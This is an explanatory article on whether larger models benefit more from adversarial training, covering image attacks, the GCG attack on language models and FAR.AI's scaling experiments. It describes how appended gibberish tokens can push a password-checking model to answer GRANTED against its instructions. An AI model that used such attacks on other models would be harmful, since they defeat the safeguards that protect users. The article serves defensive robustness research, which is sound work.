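# How the benefit of adversarial training changes with model scale

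## What adversarial training is and how its benefit is measured

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. A program alters training inputs until the model gets them wrong, and the model then trains on the altered inputs with the correct answers attached. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers in the 2010s and later applied it to language models. It takes more compute than ordinary training, sometimes far more, so it matters whether a large model benefits more from it than a small one. The answer depends on which benefits and drawbacks one counts.

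### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The best-known one, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), began as a photograph that an image classifier labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers shifted each pixel up or down, whichever increased the classifier's error, by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but the classifier now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Their explanation was that a network adds up contributions from many pixels, so tiny changes that all increase the error add up to a large effect.

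Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, as an image's pixels can, so attackers usually add words. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) built a task in which a language model checks passwords. In one example, the system password is "spinodal" and the user types "distraught", so the model should answer DENIED. The prompt also tells the model to ignore anything after the user's password. The attack appends ten tokens (words or word fragments) of near-gibberish and succeeds if the model answers GRANTED.

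In both cases the right answer stays the same. An image of a panda with shifted pixels still shows a panda, and a spam email with a few extra tokens at the end is still spam (Howe, Zając et al., 2024, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*).

### The objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make its average error on the training data small. Adversarial training does the same for the worst permitted version of each example. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the aim is

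$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the parameters. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. $\delta$ is the change to the input, $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples.

The inner step of the formula holds the model fixed and searches $S$ for the change that raises the loss most, which amounts to attacking the model. The outer step then holds the altered inputs fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them. The search then has to start again, because the updated model may have different worst cases. Many recipes also train on unaltered inputs to protect accuracy on them; Goodfellow and colleagues gave altered and unaltered inputs equal weight.

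If the inner step always found the true maximum, a loss close to zero would mean that almost no training example had a permitted change that fooled the model. Practical searches find harmful changes but aren't guaranteed to find the worst one, so a model trained only against a weak search may still fail against a stronger one.

### Threat models

The threat model consists of what the attacker may change, given by the set $S$, and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a small change in each part of the input. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

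For images, $S$ is normally a limit on the distance between the original and the altered picture, and there are several ways to measure distance:

- An l-infinity limit caps the change to any single pixel value but lets all of them move at once. A common cap is 8/255, or eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale.
- An l2 limit caps the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The attacker can move some pixels further by moving others less.
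- An l1 limit caps the plain sum of the changes, so the attacker can spend the whole allowance on a few pixels.

These sets overlap only in part, and training against one of them carries no guarantee for the others.

Distance limits make less sense for chatbots. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, note that no human checks the prompt, so an attacker gains little by making the attack invisible. They propose limiting the attacker's compute instead, measured by the number of times the model is run. Experiments on text often also fix the number and position of the added tokens. Howe and colleagues add ten tokens at the end when they train with gradient-based attacks, and for some tests they put the tokens at the beginning or 90% of the way through the text.

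### PGD, AutoAttack and GCG

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack on images and the usual choice for the inner step of training. It starts from a small random change, computes the gradient, and moves every pixel one small step in whichever direction raises the loss. If a pixel has gone past the limit, the algorithm moves it back, which is the "projection", and then the process repeats. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate the compute needed for a ten-step version, measured in forward passes (runs of the model from input to output). An ordinary training step takes the compute of about three forward passes, one for the run itself and two for the backward pass that works out how to change the parameters. Each PGD step takes about two, so ten steps take twenty. The unaltered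 image takes one more, and the training update takes six because it uses both versions of the image. The total is 27, nine times the compute of ordinary training.

PGD can also make a model look robust when it isn't. If a classifier's output scores are very large, the computed gradient can round to zero, and an attack that follows the gradient then misses harmful changes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to catch such cases, and it is now the standard test for image classifiers. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one is a different gradient-based attack called FAB, and one, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail. The gradient-based attacks alone can take about 1,900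 steps per image, compared with ten for the training attack above, so training on AutoAttack would require many times more compute.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which does for text roughly what PGD does for images. The search is harder because nothing lies halfway between two tokens. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on a batch of candidates, keeps the best, and repeats. Those trial runs use most of the compute. Howe and colleagues test 128 candidates per step and use up to 64 steps during training, which comes to about 8,200 trial runs for one attacked example. Training on that example once takes as much compute as three trial runs. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more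 compute than attacks on images.

Attacked examples take so much compute to generate that it is worth reusing them. Howe and colleagues train in rounds. In each round, they attack the current model, add 200 new attacked examples to a growing pool, and train on a mixture of the pool and clean data.

### Compute and power laws

Researchers write $N$ for the number of parameters in a model and $D$ for the amount of training data, which is measured in tokens for language models. They count computation in FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual estimate that a forward pass takes about $2N$ FLOPs per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so training takes about $6ND$ FLOPs in total. A model with one billion parameters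 trained on 300 billion tokens needs roughly $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs.

The factor of 6 applies to language models trained without attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues replace it with 7,822 for adversarial training of their image networks, where $D$ is measured in images.

Much of the evidence on scale is expressed as power laws, which are relationships of the form $y = ax^b$. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes them as the main form in earlier work on how language models improve with size and data. On a chart with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope $b$. Doubling $x$ multiplies $y$ by $2^b$. In Kaplan and colleagues' law for model size, the exponent is about −0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95.

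The exponent for compute is usually positive, and a value below 1 means that compute grows more slowly than model size. For example, if the compute needed to reach some level of robustness grows as $N^{0.6}$, a model ten times larger needs about four times as much. A fitted exponent describes the range of models in the experiment, and applying it beyond that range is extrapolation.

### Five measures of benefit

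Studies measure robustness in two ways. Work on language models mostly reports the attack success rate, the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong under attack. Work on images mostly reports robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If attacks succeed 20% of the time against each of two models, and their clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) is 95% and 80%, their robust accuracy is 76% and 64%. A larger model can therefore have higher robust accuracy because its clean accuracy is higher, even if attacks succeed against it just as often.

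Both figures depend on how strong the attack is. An attack that beats every model, or none, doesn't show which models are more robust. A fixed number of GCG steps also takes more compute on a larger model, because every step runs the model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore measures attacks in compute, to distinguish models that resist attacks better from models that only take more compute to attack.

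The first three measures set a target, such as an attack success rate of 10%, and differ in how they count the resources needed to reach it.

**Sample efficiency** is how many attacked examples, or rounds of training, the model needs to reach a target level of robustness. It matters most when examples are scarce. Howe and colleagues give the example of human red-teamers, who attack a model by hand and whose output a developer cannot easily increase.

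**FLOPs to a target** measures compute efficiency. The count should include the compute used to search for attacked examples as well as to train on them. It also depends on how the target is defined. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) counts compute until the attack success rate falls to 10% or less and is still there at the next checkpoint, with clean accuracy within two points of where it began. The accuracy condition excludes models such as a spam filter that stops every attack by labeling all email as spam.

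**Pretraining share to a target** divides the same FLOPs by those spent on pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data. It suits a developer who sets aside a fixed fraction of the budget for defense.

An invented example shows how these measures can give different results. Two language models were pretrained on the same data, and the large one has ten times as many parameters as the small one. Finding one attacked example and training on it takes 1 unit of compute for the small model and 10 for the large one.

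| Invented figures | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Attacked examples to reach the target | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Compute to reach the target (units) | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Pretraining compute (units) | 10 million | 100 million |
| Pretraining share | 0.05% | 0.02% |

The large model needs fewer than half as many examples as the small one, but defending it takes four times as much compute. That compute is a smaller share of what pretraining used. One could therefore truthfully report from this table that size helps or that it hurts, depending on the measure. The figures follow the $N^{0.6}$ law above. With the same pretraining data at every size, pretraining compute grows in proportion to $N$, so the share used for defense shrinks as $N^{-0.4}$. With any exponent between 0 and 1, larger models need more compute for defense but a smaller share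 of pretraining compute. If developers also increase the amount of pretraining data, $D$, as models grow, the share shrinks faster, but the compute needed for defense does not fall.

**Protection against unseen attacks.** A developer does not know in advance which attacks a model will face. An unseen attack is one used in testing but not in training. It may be a longer run of the training attack, a different algorithm, or a different threat model. Comparing large and small models on unseen attacks shows whether large models transfer more of what they learned in training.

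**Clean accuracy lost.** Adversarial training can reduce a model's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unmodified inputs. This loss is measured in percentage points and compared with the robustness gained. If the loss shrinks as models get larger, large models benefit more in a way that the other measures would not show.

### Three claims about size

"Larger models are more robust" can mean that they are more robust before adversarial training, that they gain robustness faster during it, or that they end up more robust once further training stops helping. On a chart of attack success rate against training rounds, these are the curve's starting height, its steepness, and the level at which it flattens out.

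A model that starts out more robust can reach a target in fewer rounds of training without learning faster. In another invented example, attacks at first succeed 90% of the time against the small model and 60% against the large one, and every round of training halves both figures. The large model gets below 10% after three rounds and the small one after four. The large model is more sample-efficient if we count rounds, but both models improve at the same rate. Showing that one model learns faster requires comparing their rates of improvement or starting them from the same level.

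Claims about models' final robustness are the hardest to test, because if a curve is still falling when the experiment stops, its final level is unknown. Comparing models after the same number of rounds is also unfair, because each round takes more compute for a larger model. Howe and colleagues note that small models would need many more rounds of training before anyone could conclude that they cannot reach the same robustness for the same compute.

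## Why adversarial training needs larger networks than ordinary training

The oldest reason to expect large models to gain more from adversarial training is that they have more capacity, meaning they can represent a wider range of functions. Capacity grows with the number of layers (depth) and the number of units in each layer (width). Mądry and colleagues illustrate the argument with two groups of points on a plane that a straight line can separate. An l-infinity attack can move each point anywhere within a small square around it, so a robust classifier has to give the same answer throughout the square. The straight line cuts through some squares, and only a line with several bends avoids them all.

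A classifier's decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes from one class to another. The argument for larger networks has two premises: this boundary has to be more complex to withstand attacks than to separate clean inputs, and a small network can have enough capacity for the simple boundary but not the complex one. If both are true, extra capacity should help more in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

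### Experiments on small networks

Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Their smallest network had 2 filters (pattern detectors that slide across the image) in its first layer, 4 in its second, and then a layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled these numbers, up to 16 times the original. Ordinary training could make even the small networks accurate. Training against PGD, which could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, made the smallest ones give the same digit for every image. No attack can change that answer, but it is right only about a tenth of the time. A network of the largest size correctly classified 98.8% of clean images, and 89.3% under the strongest attack the researchers tried.

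They also used CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, and let the attacks change each pixel by at most 8/255. They compared a residual network (ResNet, a standard design for image classifiers) with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. They trained each network separately on clean images, on images altered by a one-step attack like the one in the panda example, and on images altered by PGD.

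| Training | Test images | Original width | Ten times wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| Ordinary | PGD | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | Clean | 87.4% | 90.3% |
| One-step attack | PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Clean | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| PGD | PGD | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Extra width did not improve accuracy against PGD when the networks were trained on a weak attack. With PGD training, width added 2.1 points of robust accuracy and 7.9 points of clean accuracy, compared with 2.5 points of clean accuracy in ordinary training. Width therefore helped more in adversarial training, but mostly on clean images. The attack caused errors on about 45% of the images the narrow network had classified correctly, and 48% for the wide network. The wide network was more accurate under attack because it classified more clean images correctly.

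The wide network's extra capacity helped it fit the attacked training images. The training loss on these images was 1.11 for the narrow network and 0.0218 for the wide one, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 33% and 98% for the correct label. The narrow network fitted clean images easily but could not fit attacked ones. The wide network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly, although it still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images.

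This evidence doesn't rule out small robust networks, since training may simply fail to find them. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) raises a related objection, that the robust models Mądry and colleagues released leave much of their capacity unused. It calls surplus capacity a liability and cites earlier work in which a very simple method, assigning each input to the class with the nearest average, resisted adversarial examples when suitably regularized. But unused capacity in a finished network is weak evidence that a small one would have done as well, because a network may need capacity during training that it doesn't need afterwards. The MNIST failures support a narrower version of the second premise, that small networks often can't learn a robust boundary with the usual training method.

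### Depth and width

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, made the most direct comparison between adversarial and ordinary training. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and residual networks of 152 to 638 layers. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 and aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class. They trained with 30 steps of PGD and tested with 2,000.

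As the capacity argument predicts, adversarial training gained more from added depth than ordinary training did. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to 44.6%, while the same change in ordinary training raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. Clean accuracy had more or less levelled off by 200 layers, but robust accuracy kept rising, to 46.7% at 638 layers.

Another experiment by Xie and Yuille shows that not every failure is due to network size. Adding clean images to the training data of the 152-layer network cut its robust accuracy from 39.2% to 20.9%. The drop came largely from batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network using statistics from a whole batch of images, rather than from a lack of capacity to handle both clean and adversarial images. When Xie and Yuille switched to a method that treats each image separately, robust accuracy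 rose to 39.0% with no added layers, a gain four times as large as the gain from quadrupling the depth.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, varied depth and width separately on CIFAR-10. They trained twelve combinations, each with the standard 50,000 training images alone and again with 500,000 additional images that another classifier had labelled. These are the robust accuracies at the four extremes:

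| Layers | Width multiplier | Standard data | With additional images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 10 | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| 28 | 20 | 51.8% | 59.9% |
| 46 | 10 | 52.0% | 59.4% |
| 46 | 20 | 53.2% | 61.1% |

Increasing depth and increasing width both help, though not every increase does. With 28 layers and the standard data, for example, raising the width multiplier from 15 to 20 made no difference. Depth was the better use of training time. A network with 46 layers and a multiplier of 15 took about as long to train as one with 28 layers and a multiplier of 20, but its robust accuracy was about one point higher on the standard data. The gains are small but larger than the variation between training runs, which was only about 0.2 points across ten runs of the smallest network.

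Such results depend on the choice of attack. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) varied the number of filters in a seven-layer network. Larger versions were better at resisting ordinary gradient-based attacks, but not an attack by Carlini and Wagner that targets the gap between the correct class's score and a wrong class's score. The paper concluded that capacity brings no real robustness. Gowal and colleagues' results are evidence against extending that conclusion to adversarial training, because their larger networks still did better in tests that included attacks on this same gap.

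### Why width can reduce stability

Attacks succeeded slightly more often against Mądry and colleagues' wide network than against their narrow one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* They separate the two conditions an image must meet to count towards robust accuracy: the network must classify the clean image correctly, and no permitted change to the image may alter the network's answer. They call the share of images that meet the second condition *perturbation stability*. This share includes images that the network consistently gets wrong.

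Adversarial training balances the two conditions. In their notation, the loss on an input $x$ with attacked version $\hat{x}$ is

$$L(x) + \lambda\,\big[L(\hat{x}) - L(x)\big]$$

The first term rewards accuracy on clean images, and the bracket penalizes any increase in loss caused by the attack. With $\lambda = 1$, the clean terms cancel, leaving only the loss on attacked images, which is Mądry and colleagues' objective. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on stability.

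Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 with the same $\lambda$. As width increased, clean accuracy rose but stability steadily fell. These effects nearly cancelled out, and a network with a width multiplier of 5 had slightly higher robust accuracy than one with a multiplier of 10.

Wu and colleagues' theoretical explanation uses the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the loss can change near an input. An attack of size $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by at most $\epsilon$ times this constant. They use the mathematics of very wide networks to argue that the constant tends to grow with width if $\lambda$ stays the same. The remedy is to raise $\lambda$ for wider networks. Developers often save compute by tuning $\lambda$ on a small network and reusing the value on a large one, so such comparisons may understate what the large network can do.

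### Robust learning can need more data

Capacity is only one thing that a robust classifier might lack. Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analyze a problem in which the shortage is of examples. Each input has $d$ coordinates and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and follows a bell-shaped distribution around one of two opposite points:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

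Here $\theta^*$ is a fixed vector that the learner doesn't know, and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in each coordinate. Suppose $d$ is 10,000, every coordinate of $\theta^*$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma$ is 5. One coordinate is very weak evidence of the class because the noise is five times the signal, but all 10,000 coordinates together identify the class almost perfectly.

One labelled example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner sets its weights to $w = yx$, which equals $\theta^*$ plus noise, and classifies a new input $x'$ by the sign of $w \cdot x'$. Multiplied by the correct label, this score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so fewer than one new input in 10,000 is misclassified.

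An attacker who knows $w$ can move every coordinate by up to 0.5. The best attack pushes each coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Because the weights are mostly noise, their average absolute value is about 4.1, so the attack removes about 20,000 from a score of 10,000 and nearly always succeeds. The errors in the weights largely cancel out on a clean input, but the attack makes them all lower the score.

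More examples fix this. If the learner averages ten examples, the noise in each weight falls from 5 to about 1.6, and the average absolute value of the weights falls to about 1.5. The attack then reduces the margin by about 7,500, which leaves 2,500 with a standard deviation of about 950, so robust accuracy is above 99%.

Averaging $n$ examples leaves noise of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each weight, and robustness requires this noise to stay below a fixed level. Ordinary accuracy needs only one example as long as $\sigma$ grows no faster than about $d^{1/4}$. If $\sigma$ grows at that rate, robust learning needs $n$ to grow in proportion to $\sigma^2$, and therefore to $\sqrt{d}$. With 100 times as many coordinates, robust learning then needs ten times as many examples, while ordinary learning still needs only one. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) also give a requirement of order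 $\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learning algorithm needs this many examples, apart from a logarithmic factor.

The example does not support the capacity argument. Both classifiers have 10,000 weights, and extra parameters would not help because the best boundary is the same flat surface with or without an attacker. The averaging rule is a version of the nearest-average method that *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* presents as a simple robust classifier.

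### The law of robustness

A theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, from *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), does connect robustness to the number of parameters. It concerns models that fit their training data and are also smooth, meaning that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. For $n$ training examples with $d$ coordinates each, a model with $p$ parameters has a Lipschitz constant $\mathcal{L}$ (here, the steepest rate at which its output can change) of at least roughly

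$$\mathcal{L} \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A network generally needs about $n$ parameters to fit $n$ labels. At that size, the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, which is very steep for images. Reducing the bound to a constant takes about $nd$ parameters, or $d$ times as many.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*: any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most of them. High-dimensional bell-shaped distributions have this property.
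- The labels contain some randomness that the inputs don't explain.
- The model fits the training labels more closely than that randomness would allow a perfect predictor to, so it has memorized some noise.
- The parameters are of limited size, and small changes to them change the model's output only slightly.

The proof is a counting argument. A fixed smooth function's values hardly vary across the inputs, so its chance of matching $n$ noisy labels is only about $e^{-nd/\mathcal{L}^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent about $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For even one of them to match the labels, $p$ has to be at least about $nd/\mathcal{L}^2$.

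For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 50,000 training images times 3,072 pixel values per image, or about 154 million. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with 36 million to 267 million parameters, a range that includes this figure. The comparison is rough because the theorem leaves constants unspecified and real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values.

The law sets a minimum size for smooth models that fit the noise in their training labels. Models that leave this noise unfitted can be smooth with fewer parameters. A model that meets the minimum may still not be smooth, and adversarial training may not find a smooth one. The law covers only the fit to training data, so it does not predict robust accuracy on new images. It also does not compare how fast small and large models improve during adversarial training. It is therefore compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that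 wider networks are less stable, because extra parameters make a smoother solution possible, but training with an unchanged $\lambda$ may not reach it.

### Capacity and examples in the prompt

Schmidt and colleagues' result concerns the number of examples, and Bubeck and Sellke's concerns the number of parameters. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study how the two interact, though without adversarial training. Their model is a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a single layer of linear attention. It uses solved examples of a regression problem in its prompt to predict the answer to a new example, without changing its parameters.

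When the attacker shifted the distribution of problems by a distance of up to $\rho$, the prompt needed roughly $a\rho^2$ more examples to keep the error at a fixed target. The coefficient $a$ fell as the researchers widened the attention heads, the parts of the model that relate the examples to one another.

| Width of attention head | Fitted coefficient $a$ |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1,195 |
| 32 | 972 |
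| 64 | 832 |
| 128 | 737 |
| 256 | 675 |

A sixteenfold increase in width lowered the coefficient by 44%. The first doubling accounted for 19% and the last for only 8%, so the benefit was levelling off. The decline comes from the simulation. The theorem in the same work predicts growth with $\rho^2$ but does not show that the coefficient falls with width.

The researchers also tested 21 real language models with up to 7 billion parameters by mislabeling some of the examples in the prompt. Larger models did not reliably tolerate more wrong labels. A 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 7-billion-parameter one from the same family, and models that could not learn from the prompt had almost no robustness at any size. Because the mislabeled examples were in the prompt, the results do not measure how many attacked examples a model needs in training. They show only that capacity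 can reduce the need for extra data in one artificial problem.

### Which premises hold

Whether a robust boundary is more complex than an ordinary one depends on the data. In Schmidt and colleagues' problem, it is not. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a problem where it is much more complex. Every coordinate except the last is $+1$ or $-1$, and an arbitrary lookup table assigns a label to each combination of these values. The last coordinate also encodes the label, but as a number so small that an attacker can erase it. An ordinary classifier only has to read the last coordinate, whereas a robust one has to learn the whole table. With 17 coordinates, the table has 65,536 entries. A thousand training examples cover at most 1.5% of them, so any learner's robust accuracy, averaged over all possible tables, is below 51%.

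A robust classifier for this problem needs far more capacity than an ordinary one because it has to store the table. Capacity alone is not enough, since the network must also be trained on the entries to learn them.

Photographs seem to lie between these extremes. Mądry and colleagues' narrow network fitted clean images but failed to fit attacked ones, so attacks make the task more complex, and a network can be too small to learn it. Xie and Yuille found that depth helped more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, which is consistent with the argument.

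A network large enough to fit its attacked training images still has to generalize to new ones, and for that, more data can help more than a larger network. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, going from the smallest of the twelve networks to the largest raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points on the standard data, while giving the smallest network the additional images raised it by 7.6 points. Prach and Lampert found something similar in networks whose design limits how fast their output can change as the input changes. These networks could fit CIFAR-10's training images robustly but did not generalize well to new ones, and the amount of training data was the main influence on their robust accuracy.

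## Robustness gained per training example in language models

Robust image classifiers can benefit more from extra data than from extra layers, which raises the question of whether large models can manage with less data. For language models, the most detailed evidence comes from a team led by FAR.AI, which published its experiments in three versions: a workshop paper in July 2024, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe et al.); a longer paper, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2024); and a final version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 (Howe et al.). In the final version, larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. The team changed its view on whether larger models also learn faster.

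### Models and tasks

Most of the experiments use Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens, so differences between the models come almost entirely from size. Howe and colleagues replaced each model's last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels. The resulting classifiers have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The team also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The effect of size is harder to isolate in these models because, by the team's estimate, the smallest was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens and the others on 10.5 trillion.

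The model performs six tasks. In Spam it decides whether an email is spam, and in IMDB whether a film review is positive. In Helpful and Harmless it compares two conversations with an AI assistant and chooses the one in which the assistant is more helpful or less harmful, respectively. PasswordMatch is the password check described earlier. In WordLength the model decides which of two words is longer. In one example the words are "initial" and "smooch", and the attack appends ten tokens of gibberish to make the model choose "smooch". The prompt includes an instruction to ignore everything after the second word.

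The researchers first gave each model ordinary training on its task for three passes through the data. Every model reached more than 83% accuracy, and larger models were consistently more accurate. The attack success rate does not include this difference in accuracy.

### One round of training

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers run GCG against the current model on a random sample of clean examples and add 200 attacked examples to the pool. They then train the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from 20,000 clean examples. Attacked examples can make up at most 80% of these 1,000.

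| Round | Attacked examples in the pool | Attacked examples in the training set | Clean examples in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| 3 | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

According to *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about the project, training includes clean examples because a model trained only on attacked ones would forget how to do the original task.

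From round 5 on, the pool is too big to use whole, so the researchers sample from it. They rank its examples by the model's loss on them and by how recent they are, then average the two ranks. An example with average rank $r_i$ gets a sampling weight of $e^{0.005\,r_i}$, where a higher rank means a higher loss and a more recent attack. Moving up about 140 places doubles the weight, and moving up 1,000 places multiplies it by about 150. The training set therefore consists mostly of recent attacks that still fool the model.

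The attack also gets longer as training goes on. Against a fixed number of GCG steps, a model eventually becomes so robust that the attack hardly ever succeeds. In round $r$ of a run with $R$ rounds, the number of steps is therefore

$$k = 8 + 56\,\frac{r}{R}$$

which reaches 64 in the last round. The main tests use 128 steps, twice the longest attack in training, on examples held out from training.

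### Fewer rounds for larger models

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Five rounds add only 1,000 attacked examples to the pool, but the model trains on many of them more than once. Counting repeats, 2,800 of the 5,000 examples it processes are attacked ones.

Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, both for Pythia on Spam and IMDB and for Qwen2.5 on Spam and Harmless. The paper's second version gives the most detailed figures for Spam, from a weaker test with 12 GCG steps. Before adversarial training, the attack succeeded more than half the time against all but one of the Pythia models, and more than 75% of the time against the three smallest. After five rounds, it succeeded less than 10% of the time against all of them, and 1% of the time or less against the three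 largest. These figures are medians of three training runs.

### A head start or faster learning

Of the two possible reasons that larger models need fewer rounds, Howe and colleagues favor the head start in the final version of their paper. They write that large and small models appear to benefit "proportionally" from training. Within each family, models of all sizes improve at comparable rates, so large models that start with an advantage keep it but do not widen it. The earlier invented example, in which both models' attack success rates halved every round, follows the same pattern.

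The head start that larger models have before adversarial training varies a lot by task. On IMDB, a 10-step attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest undefended Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On WordLength, model size made no difference. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

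On the Spam task, the largest models were clearly more robust than the others after five rounds of adversarial training, even though starting robustness varied irregularly with model size. This is hard to explain by a head start alone. Either larger models learn somewhat faster on this task, or something else in the experiment helped them.

The evidence that size matters is weaker for Qwen2.5. In the 128-step test on Harmless, the Qwen2.5 sizes were harder to tell apart than the Pythia sizes were on Spam. The Qwen2.5 models also span only a factor of 14 in size, compared with about 1,500 for Pythia, so one would expect smaller differences.

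### A training schedule that depends on size

The training schedule could have helped the largest models. Howe and colleagues wanted to use similar amounts of compute on each model, so they gave smaller models more rounds. A model with 1 billion parameters got 8 rounds, and the number varied in inverse proportion to size, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 60. Without these limits, the smallest model would have had about a thousand rounds and the largest less than one. Because of the limits, the largest model used very roughly 130 times as much compute as the smallest over a full run.

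The length of the attack depends on how much of the run has passed, so it grows much faster in a short run than in a long one. Counting rounds from 1, the formula gives these numbers of GCG steps:

| Parameters | Rounds in the full run | Steps in round 1 | Steps in round 3 | Steps in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 million | 60 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| 1 billion | 8 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| 11.6 billion | 5 | 19 | 42 | 64 |

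Over five rounds, every model gets 1,000 new attacked examples, but the attack averages about 42 steps per example for the largest model and 11 for the smallest. A longer search finds more changes that fool the model, so the model probably learns more from each example. The Spam test uses a 12-step attack. By round 5, the smallest model had trained on attacks about that long, and the largest on attacks up to five times as long.

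This probably exaggerates the advantage of size, though by how much is uncertain. Large models are often harder to attack to begin with, so a longer attack on one may succeed only as often as a short attack on a small model.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that the schedule doesn't account for the whole effect. First, the workshop version used a 10-step training attack for every model size, and larger models still responded better. The second is an estimate of compute, which includes the extra steps in a longer attack. Using the team's released Pythia data, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* estimates that a defender needs compute in proportion to $N^{0.60}$ to reduce the attack success rate to 10%. Running a model once takes compute in proportion to $N$, so the number of runs needed for attacking and training together must fall as roughly $N^{-0.40}$. Larger models therefore needed fewer runs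 as well as fewer examples. This only partly corrects for the schedule, because many short attacks may not have the same effect as fewer long ones.

### How the claims changed between versions

The team's account of size became more cautious with each version, while the experiment itself was also changing.

| | July 2024 | Second version (2024) | Final version (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model families | Pythia | Pythia | Pythia, Qwen2.5 |
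| Tasks | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GCG steps in training | 10 | 8 rising to 64 | 8 rising to 64 |
| Rounds | 10, with some runs of 30 | 5 to 60, by size | 5 to 60, by size |
| Effect of size before adversarial training | Little or none | Modest on most tasks, unreliable | Unreliable |
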